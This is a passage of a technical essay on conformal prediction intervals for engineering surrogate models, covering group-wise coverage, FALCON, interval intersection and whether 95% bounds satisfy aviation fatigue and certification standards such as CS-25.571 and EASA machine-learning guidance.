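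Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues recommend their confidence-based guarantee for this situation, and argue that it keeps regional bounds useful when the regional calibration sets are small. The guarantee does show how weak those bounds can be. With 20 independent errors at a location, we can be 95% confident that the largest covers at least 86% of cases there. With four errors per location, as in the wing study, that figure falls to 47%. Choosing a different rank cannot improve these figures, because the largest error already has the highest rank.

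Larger groups help somewhat. Grouping the wing study's 152 calibration cases by their four stress-concentration values gives 38 errors per group. Each group's 95% bound is still its largest error, because using the second largest requires at least 39 errors.

### Groups must be known before the answer is

An engineer can't check whether a new part belongs to a group defined by the true value. The wing study's restriction on true lives has the same problem. Groups should instead depend on the inputs, such as location or mission, or on the surrogate's prediction.

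Lacasa and colleagues break this rule in their output-based model, which takes percentiles of the error separately for different reserve factors. They define the model using the true reserve factor and plot the errors against true values, although one caption refers to predicted values.

Suppose the error bound is ±0.02 for panels with a true reserve factor below 2 and ±0.10 for the rest. The surrogate predicts 1.95 for a panel, so the engineer uses the ±0.02 bound and gets a range of 1.93 to 1.97. If the true value is 2.04, it falls outside that range, even though the error of 0.09 is within the ±0.10 bound that applies to the panel.

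Grouping by prediction avoids this, but the guarantee then covers parts predicted to be short-lived rather than parts that really are. If the surrogate mistakes a short-lived part for a long-lived one, that part goes in the long-lived group, even though it is the kind of part an inspector worries about.

To guarantee coverage for groups based on the true value, the engineer has to test each candidate value against the bound for its own group. For the prediction of 1.95, the passing candidates run from 1.93 to 1.97 in the group below 2 and from 2.00 to 2.05 in the group at 2 or above. Keeping both ranges gives 95% coverage for panels whose true value is below 2 and, separately, for panels whose true value is 2 or above.

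### Intervals that widen with difficulty

An engineer can let the interval width vary with the input instead of sorting cases into groups. The scaled score described earlier does this, and how well it protects the critical parts depends on how accurately it estimates their difficulty. The table uses the same ordinary and critical parts as before and assumes plenty of calibration data. In the third row, the difficulty estimate is right for ordinary parts but half what it should be for critical ones.

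| Method | Bound, ordinary parts | Bound, critical parts | Coverage, ordinary | Coverage, critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 95% bound for all parts | 4.5% | 4.5% | 98.9% | 59.6% |
| Separate 95% bounds | 3.0% | 15.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Scaled, difficulty of critical parts underestimated by half | 3.4% | 8.4% | 96.5% | 81.3% |
| One 99.5% bound for all parts | 15.0% | 15.0% | Over 99.9% | 95.0% |

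Scaling with a poor estimate is much better than a single bound, but coverage of the critical parts is still well below 95%. The first three rows all have exactly 95% overall coverage, so a test that reports only the overall figure couldn't distinguish them.

Conformalised quantile regression, which Romano, Patterson and Candès proposed in 2019, learns the two ends of the interval directly:

1. Train a network to predict the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the true value for each input. The training penalty is lopsided. For the upper percentile, predicting too low costs 39 times as much per unit as predicting too high, which pushes the prediction up until about 97.5% of the training values lie below it.
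2. For each calibration case, measure how far the true value lies outside the predicted range. The score is positive outside the range and negative inside it.
3. Take the k-th smallest score and move both ends of every new range outwards by that amount, or inwards if it is negative.

Suppose the network predicts a range of 18,000 to 23,000 flights. A true life of 23,400 scores 400, and a true life of 20,000 scores −2,000. If the k-th smallest score is 300, the final range is 17,700 to 23,300.

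The range can be lopsided and can widen where errors are larger, but the adjustment in step 3 is the same for every input and guarantees only the overall coverage. If the network's percentiles are poor in some region, the final intervals are poor there too. In their formulas for the score and the interval, Dubey and colleagues print the lower percentile where the upper one belongs, so anyone coding from them would get intervals of constant width centred on the lower percentile. Their later formula for the same type of interval is correct.

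### A local correction for particle-physics surrogates

In July 2026, Dubey and colleagues compared these methods on surrogates for scattering amplitudes, which determine how likely a particle collision is to produce a given outcome. One surrogate was for collisions that produce a Z boson and a gluon. This pair rarely has a large combined mass, so the surrogate had little training data for those cases.

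All the conformal methods reached their 68% coverage target overall. But the surrogate's uncertainty estimates were too large at low masses, where most of the data lie, and too small at high masses. Calibration narrowed all the intervals to correct the low-mass estimates, which reduced coverage at high masses. In parts of the high-mass region, coverage with quantile regression fell almost to zero.

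Their remedy, called FALCON, adds a local correction:

1. Choose ten regions spaced evenly along the mass axis and compute 100 new amplitudes in each.
2. Calculate a separate conformal bound in each region.
3. Draw straight lines between these ten bounds to get a correction for every mass.
4. Build the correction into the score, by division for scaled errors and by subtraction for quantile regression.
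5. Calibrate the new score on 5,000 further cases in the usual way.

The last step restores the overall guarantee because the correction is fixed before the calibration cases are used, so the new scores are still exchangeable.

Coverage then stayed close to 68% across the mass range until the data became too sparse to measure it. For targets from 10% to 90%, it fluctuated by about 10 percentage points at around 800 GeV. Coverage for a second surrogate, for collisions that produce two gluons, stayed between the target and 10 points above it over most of the range.

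These results are encouraging, but local coverage is still an empirical finding. The main plots measure it in ten evenly spaced windows, which favours FALCON because its correction is also computed in ten evenly spaced windows. Dubey and colleagues ran a harder test, in which the noise added to the training data peaked sharply at 200 GeV. The nearest correction regions were centred at about 132 and 247 GeV. When the peak was wide enough to reach them, FALCON maintained its coverage. When it was narrower, coverage at the peak fell to about 40%, compared with about 27% for ordinary conformal intervals. This illustrates the impossibility result, since the method can't correct a problem that none of its data reflect.

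They didn't test a 95% target, which depends on rarer errors. The number of simulations needed also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Dividing each of three inputs into ten ranges would make 1,000 regions and require 100,000 new simulations. For a wing surrogate with six flight parameters, the engineer would have to choose the one or two that matter most.

### Intersecting 28 intervals

Lacasa and colleagues end their validation method with a model that combines intervals at several scales. For each predicted reserve factor, they build 28 intervals: one global, one based on the output, and one for each of the 26 inputs. Their final interval is the intersection of all 28.

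This is the choice that they wrongly call the most conservative. It misses the true value whenever any of the 28 intervals does, so with each interval at 95%, the possibilities are:

| How the misses overlap | Coverage of the intersection |
|---|---|
| All intervals miss the same cases | 95% |
| The misses are independent | 23.8% |
| Worst case | No guaranteed minimum |

The last row follows from adding up the misses. Each interval can miss a different 5% of cases, so with 20 intervals, every case could be missed by at least one. The real loss would be much smaller, because all 28 intervals surround the same prediction and a very large error falls outside most of them. How much smaller can only be found by measuring it, and Lacasa and colleagues report coverage only for the separate models, not for the intersection.

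Intersecting the overall bound (4.5%) with the separate group bounds (3.0% for ordinary parts and 15.0% for critical ones) leaves bounds of 3.0% and 4.5%, respectively. Overall coverage drops to 91.5%, and coverage of the critical parts falls back to 59.6%. The intersection discards their 15.0% bound, which was correctly wider because these parts are harder to predict.

There are three safer ways to combine the intervals:

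- **Take the union**, the range that contains all the intervals. In the example, coverage is 98.9% for ordinary parts and 95% for critical ones. If each input's interval covers 95% of cases in each of its groups, the union does too. The price is width.
- **Raise the level of each interval** to 1 − 0.05/28, or 99.82%, with the Bonferroni correction used for the runway boxes. The intersection then covers at least 95% of all cases. Each bound needs at least 559 calibration cases, and the guarantee applies only overall, because the misses could still concentrate in one group.
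- **Calibrate the intersection itself.** The engineer treats it as a first guess, measures how far the true values lie outside it on new calibration cases, and widens it as in conformalised quantile regression. This also guarantees only overall coverage.

The output-based interval needs the predicted reserve factor instead of the true one in all three. The union is the natural choice for safety, since the purpose of looking at separate inputs is to find where the global interval is too narrow.

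### Splitting the input space until each region has an answer

Sometimes an engineer needs to know which operating conditions are safe more than the exact value at each one. In *Statistical Verification using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024) use calibration to set the boundaries between groups. They start with a simulator, a range of parameters such as an aircraft's starting altitude and speed, and a safety requirement. They give each simulation a score that is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if it did not.

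For each region of the parameter space, the method simulates a fresh sample, fits a surrogate to half of it, and uses the other half to compute a 95% conformal bound, d. It then finds the surrogate's lowest and highest predictions in the region. If the lowest prediction minus d is positive, the method labels the region safe. If the highest plus d is negative, it labels the region unsafe. Otherwise it splits the region and repeats the process on each piece, until the pieces reach a minimum size.

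In a test with an underpowered car that has to climb a hill, random halving used 457 regions, and splitting at the point where a Gaussian process was most uncertain used 364. Both labelled about 89% of the parameter space safe. For a simulated F-16 in level flight, the method labelled 67% of the space safe and 33% unsafe.

The labels are less certain than they look. With 100 simulations per region, the bound is the second largest of 50 errors, and its realised coverage is below 95% in 28% of regions. Qin and colleagues also apply the average guarantee to each region that passes the test, although a region is more likely to pass when its bound happens to be too small. Using the surrogate's lowest prediction for the whole region adds a safety margin that partly offsets this.

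The paper's tests on an insulin simulator used ten simulations per region, which left five errors for calibration. Its algorithm can't produce a finite 95% bound from five errors. Using the largest of the five as the bound gives 83% marginal coverage. The paper's claim that the method gives the required guarantee with any number of samples is true only if infinite intervals count.

For the F-16's ground-collision system, the method labelled 96% of the space unsafe, which matched a dense grid of simulations poorly. Qin and colleagues attribute the mismatch to a surrogate that fitted most points and smoothed over the rest. With valid bounds, a poor fit should have led to regions labelled "unknown", so either the safe points made up less than 5% of each region, few enough for a 95% bound to miss, or some of the bounds were too small.

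An engineer can check a region labelled safe by running new simulations instead of relying on the surrogate. If 59 simulations drawn from the region all meet the requirement, the engineer can be 95% confident that at least 95% of it is safe. The surrogate can still help decide where to split regions, because the check uses only data that played no part in drawing them. With hundreds of regions, though, the 5% chance of error applies to each check, so some checks could pass regions that are less than 95% safe.

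## Is a 95% prediction interval enough for certification?

A 95% prediction interval is not enough by itself. Established criteria in aviation and nuclear safety pair a coverage figure with a confidence level and rely on further protection for cases outside that coverage. An ordinary conformal interval provides only the coverage figure. European rules for machine learning are still in draft and focus on the evidence an applicant must provide, not on one statistical method.

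### What the fatigue rule requires

CS-25.571, the European fatigue rule for large aeroplanes, sets no coverage level for predictions of fatigue life. It requires the manufacturer to show that fatigue, corrosion, manufacturing defects and accidental damage won't cause a catastrophic failure during the aircraft's operational life. For most structure, the manufacturer assumes that damage exists and shows that inspectors will find it before the structure becomes too weak. This approach, called damage tolerance, depends on how fast cracks grow. The wing surrogate of Ladrón and colleagues predicts the number of flights before a detectable crack starts, so it supplies only part of the evidence the rule requires.

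The surrogate's output is closer to the rule's other route, safe life, which manufacturers use where damage tolerance is impractical, as it often is for landing gear. They show by analysis and tests that the part will have no detectable cracks during its service life. Because nominally identical parts crack at very different times, they divide the demonstrated life by a scatter factor, often between three and five. With a factor of three, a typical life of 60,000 flights becomes an approved life of 20,000.

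The factor of three is already needed to cover the scatter between parts, so it can't also absorb a surrogate error of 13.5%. Suppose the base-10 logarithm of the lives of identical parts follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.14, a plausible figure for aluminium. About one part in 3,000 then cracks before a third of the typical life. If an uncorrected surrogate overpredicted the typical life by 13.5%, about one part in 780 would crack before a third of the predicted life. The engineer should therefore divide by both factors, which gives 60,000 / (1.135 × 3) = 17,621 flights.

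### Coverage with a confidence level attached

Certification already has a statistical standard for material strength. Because samples of the same alloy vary in strength, CS-25.613 sets out how far below the average the design strength must be. If the failure of a single member would make the assembly lose its structural integrity, at least 99% of the material must be stronger than the design value, with 95% confidence. If other members can take over the load, 90% is enough, with the same confidence. Engineers call these design values A-basis and B-basis, respectively.

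By Wilks's rule, an engineer who uses the weakest specimen as the design value needs 29 specimens for a B-basis value and 299 for an A-basis value. Fitting a distribution to the test results can reduce these numbers, but the result then depends on the fitted distribution being accurate in its lower tail.

Nuclear engineers use a 95/95 criterion, meaning 95% probability with 95% confidence. For example, if a film of steam forms on a fuel rod in a pressurised-water reactor, the rod can't shed its heat and may be damaged. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts a design if there is a 95% probability, at 95% confidence, that no such film forms on the hottest rod.

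Analysts use the same criterion for accidents in which a reactor loses its coolant. They draw the uncertain inputs at random, run the slow simulation 59 times, and compare the highest temperature of the fuel's metal cladding with the US limit of 1,204 °C. For a joint statement about three quantities, such as peak temperature, oxidation and hydrogen production, they need 124 runs.

These criteria tolerate misses of 5% or 10% partly because other factors limit the risk. B-basis values are for structure with an alternative load path, and loss-of-coolant accidents are rare. The steam-film criterion also covers normal operation, but it is set for the hottest rod, and most other rods are further from the limit. A surrogate with a 95/95 bound would need a similar argument for why the remaining 5% is acceptable.

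If the wing study's roughly 87 calibration errors were independent, using the largest as the bound would meet a 95/95 criterion. But that bound would cover 99% of cases with only 58% confidence, well short of the 95% confidence the A-basis standard requires, so the data are too few for a location where a single failure could be catastrophic.

### What EASA asks of machine learning

Conventional software assurance traces each line of code back to a requirement, which doesn't work for the weights of a neural network. In a joint study, covered in Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft*, EASA and the Swiss start-up Daedalean proposed "learning assurance" as a substitute. The study uses "generalisation" to mean how well performance on the development data carries over to operation, usually measured by average error. A small gap in average error is useful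 evidence, but it doesn't limit the error at any one wing location.

EASA carried learning assurance and the operational design domain (the range of conditions for which a model is meant to work) into its concept paper on AI. The agency also funded a research project on how to test whether data are complete and representative, how well a model generalises, and how robust it is. The project produced the *MLEAP Final Report* (2024).

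Binding rules are further off. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal's requirements are technology-independent. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also opened a ten-week comment period on a new issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation.

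The clearest short statement of what the agency wants is a paper that EASA (2026) wrote for a conference of aviation authorities in Kuala Lumpur. It suggests questions for regulators to put to applicants:

| Subject | What the applicant should be able to show |
|---|---|
| Performance | That the model performs well enough for its function, generalises and is robust |
| Operating domain | Where the domain ends, and what the system should not be used for |
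| Validation | Evidence for normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, linked to the safety assessment |
| Data | How the datasets were selected and why they are representative |
| After approval | How the operator will detect drifting data and falling performance |

The paper doesn't mention conformal prediction or set a coverage or confidence level. An applicant could offer a conformal bound as evidence of performance, but would have to justify both the 95% level and the method.

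The joint industry standard for machine learning in aviation was also still a draft when it last went out for comment. A joint committee of SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe has worked on the subject since 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments until mid-September of that year. The committee's slides on *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, and EUROCAE planned supporting information for June 2027. The standard covers aeronautical systems and equipment implemented with machine learning, whereas a fatigue surrogate is a design-office tool that is not installed on the aircraft.

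EASA's principle is that if someone fully and independently verifies a tool's outputs, the tool may not need qualification, the formal approval that lets an organisation rely on it. If people rely on an output in a safety-related activity without that verification, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

### A domain is not a distribution

EASA asks about the operating domain, which is a set of boundaries, such as altitudes from 0 to 25,000 feet and a range of aircraft masses. But a conformal coverage guarantee also depends on how often each condition inside those boundaries occurs. Two operators could stay within the same domain and get very different coverage from the same bound if one flew mostly at high altitude and the other mostly near the ground.

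Lacasa and colleagues recommend spreading simulations evenly across the inputs when data are hard to obtain, with methods such as Latin hypercube sampling. This works well for training a surrogate because it leaves few large gaps. But a calibration set built this way supports coverage for missions spread evenly over the domain, and real missions are not. An applicant would need to state the expected mix of missions as well as the boundaries of the domain, and either draw the calibration cases from that mix or reweight them to match it.

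Filling the domain also takes a lot of data, because the number of regions to sample grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Dividing each of the wing surrogate's six flight parameters into ten ranges would give a million combinations, and the wing study had seven missions, each with a handful of segments. Most combinations will never occur in a real flight, but seven missions can't show which of the remaining ones are difficult.

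### How often does it fail, and how sure are we?

Coppola and Mazo argue that conformal prediction is the wrong tool for certifying safety. A certifier wants to know how often the system fails and how confident we can be in that figure, which is what a binomial confidence interval, such as Clopper–Pearson, is designed for. They criticise three 2024 papers on control systems and robots for using a conformal guarantee instead, even though those papers used the version with a confidence level.

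They object that this guarantee applies to the predicted set of outcomes, not the failure rate. In their example with two calibration runs, if the true unsafe rate is above the limit, the method reaches its stated confidence only by sometimes predicting "safe or unsafe", which is always correct. Whenever it predicts only "safe", its coverage is below the stated level.

They are right that a prediction of "safe" doesn't estimate the failure rate, but their conclusion that the approach can't yield a valid confidence interval for that rate is too strong.

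Suppose the engineer decides in advance to run 100 simulations, and to state that the unsafe rate is at most 5% if at most one run is unsafe, and otherwise to state no limit. With suitable settings, the conformal method amounts to this procedure. If the true rate is above 5%, the chance of seeing at most one unsafe run is at most about 3.7%. A confidence level of 96.3% means only that the engineer makes a false statement at most about 3.7% of the time, whatever the true rate is.

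If the true rate is 6%, every statement that it is at most 5% is false, as Coppola and Mazo's example emphasises, but the engineer would make that statement in only 1.5% of such exercises. Clopper–Pearson has the same property. One unsafe run in 100 gives an upper limit of 4.7% at 95% confidence, which is too low if the true rate is 6%.

Clopper–Pearson is still the better choice for pass/fail results, because its upper limit changes with the number of unsafe runs. No unsafe runs in 100 give a limit of 3.0%, one gives 4.7% and two give 6.2%, while the conformal version gives either a 5% limit or no limit. With Clopper–Pearson, the engineer also does not need to fix the acceptable number of unsafe runs beforehand.

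For a surrogate with continuous errors, a tolerance bound offers a stronger reply to the Delft argument. Its coverage guarantee is conditional on the calibration set, so if failure means that the error exceeds the bound, we can be 95% confident that the surrogate fails at most 5% of the time. Coppola and Mazo accept that the theorem behind this guarantee is correct. Their criticism does apply to anyone who presents the ordinary marginal guarantee as if it came with a confidence level.

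A conformal method fixes the share of misses and then finds the bound, but a certifier often already has the limit. For example, if a planning rule halves every predicted life before using it, the engineer needs to know how often the surrogate predicts more than twice the true life, and can count those cases.

In the wing study, this didn't happen in any of the roughly 84 test cases with lives between 1,000 and one million flights. If those cases were independent, the upper limit on the rate would be 3.5% at 95% confidence. But they came from as few as 21 pairs of location and mission, and 21 independent cases would give a limit of 13.3%. Among longer-lived parts, at least one prediction was more than five times the true life.

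### What a 5% miss rate means on one aircraft

A 5% miss rate at each of the 38 locations in the wing study means an average of 1.9 misses per mission. If the misses were independent, all 38 true lives would fall inside their intervals only 14% of the time. Under the same assumption, even if half of the misses were harmless underpredictions, the chance of at least one dangerous overprediction would be 62%.

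Adding aircraft doesn't average these errors out. The surrogate gives the same prediction for the same location and mission every time, so if it overpredicts the life of one location, it does so for every aircraft that flies the mission. A hundred aircraft would have about 190 misses, concentrated at the same one or two places. One full analysis of each of those places corrects the whole fleet, but the surrogate's predictions don't show which places they are.

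For a 95% chance that all 38 locations are covered, each would need a miss rate of about one in 740. So a requirement of roughly one in a thousand is not excessive for a structure with dozens of critical locations. The table shows how many independent cases, with no misses, would be needed to support each miss rate.

| Confidence | Miss rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
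| 90% | 230 | 2,302 | 23,025 |
| 95% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| 99% | 459 | 4,603 | 46,050 |

Showing with 95% confidence that a bound misses at most one case in a thousand takes 2,995 cases without a miss, nearly three times the 1,064 combinations in the wing dataset. With one miss, the requirement rises to 4,742. Even a bound with a true miss rate of one in 10,000, ten times better than required, has only a 74% chance of getting through 2,995 cases without a miss.

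Testing alone can't show that aviation's most critical systems meet their required failure rates. For equipment whose failure would be catastrophic, European guidance sets the acceptable probability of failure at around one in a billion per flight hour, and manufacturers demonstrate this by combining independent safeguards. Showing directly that a prediction interval misses only one case in a billion would take about three billion simulations.

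Extrapolating from the 95% bound to a 99.9% bound saves simulations, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumed tail of the error distribution. If the errors are exponential, a 95% bound of 13.5% corresponds to a 99.9% bound of 31%. If the share of errors above x falls as 1/x², the 99.9% bound is 95%. For a prediction of 20,000 flights, the lower limit would be about 15,300 in the first case and 10,200 in the second. An engineer can't tell from 84 test cases which assumption is right.

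### Where a surrogate can be used now

Some questions concern only an average, which is much easier to certify. In *Formal Certification of Surrogate Models for Cyber-Physical Systems Verification*, Esposito and Picchiami estimated how far the water level in a drinking-water pumping system strays from its reference value, averaged over all operating scenarios, to within 2% with 98% confidence. Direct simulation took about 60,600 runs and six hours. With a surrogate, they needed 1,000 runs for training and about 4,500 more to certify that its mean relative error was about 1.1%. They then evaluated the surrogate about 82,000 times in four seconds.

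The whole process took 32 minutes. The method reports failure if the surrogate's mean error exceeds the allowed error in the answer. Its guarantee doesn't cover individual scenarios, where the surrogate could be badly wrong. A fatigue team could use the same approach to compare the average damage from two fleet plans, but not to approve the life of a particular wing joint.

For individual locations, the surrogate is most useful for deciding where to run the standard analysis first. Suppose a part must last 20,000 flights and the scatter factor is three, so its typical life must be at least 60,000 flights. Adding the 13.5% bound as a margin raises the threshold for the surrogate's prediction to 68,100. Engineers would then analyze a location with a predicted life of 65,000 first, even though its prediction exceeds 60,000, and one with 200,000 last. For a mission unlike those in the calibration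 data, they could double the 60,000 instead, which would only add some early simulations.

The order of analysis matters, but so does whether the engineer analyses every location. If the engineer eventually does so by the standard method, that verifies all the surrogate's outputs, and by EASA's principle the tool may not need qualification. If the engineer skips the locations at the back of the queue because the surrogate predicts they are safe, the safety case relies on the surrogate for those locations. Their certification then depends entirely on the bound, including in the 5% of cases where it fails.

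Screening still saves a lot of work in early design, when a team might consider 50 candidate missions and run the full chain of simulations on only the three it keeps. Neophytides (2026), in *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development*, recommends a similar arrangement for aerospace AI in general, with uncertainty estimates, tests under changed conditions and a deterministic fallback. For a fatigue surrogate, the fallback is the standard analysis.

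Each full analysis also tests the surrogate, but the locations at the front of the queue are a biased sample because engineers chose them for their short predicted lives. A team that wants evidence for a later qualification should also analyse locations and missions picked at random from everything it screened, and record how many errors exceed the bound. If the errors for the first 59 random picks are all within the bound, the team has a 95/95 result for the missions it considers. A bound with 99% coverage would pass that test only 55% of the time, so the team should decide the sample size and the acceptable number of misses before it starts.
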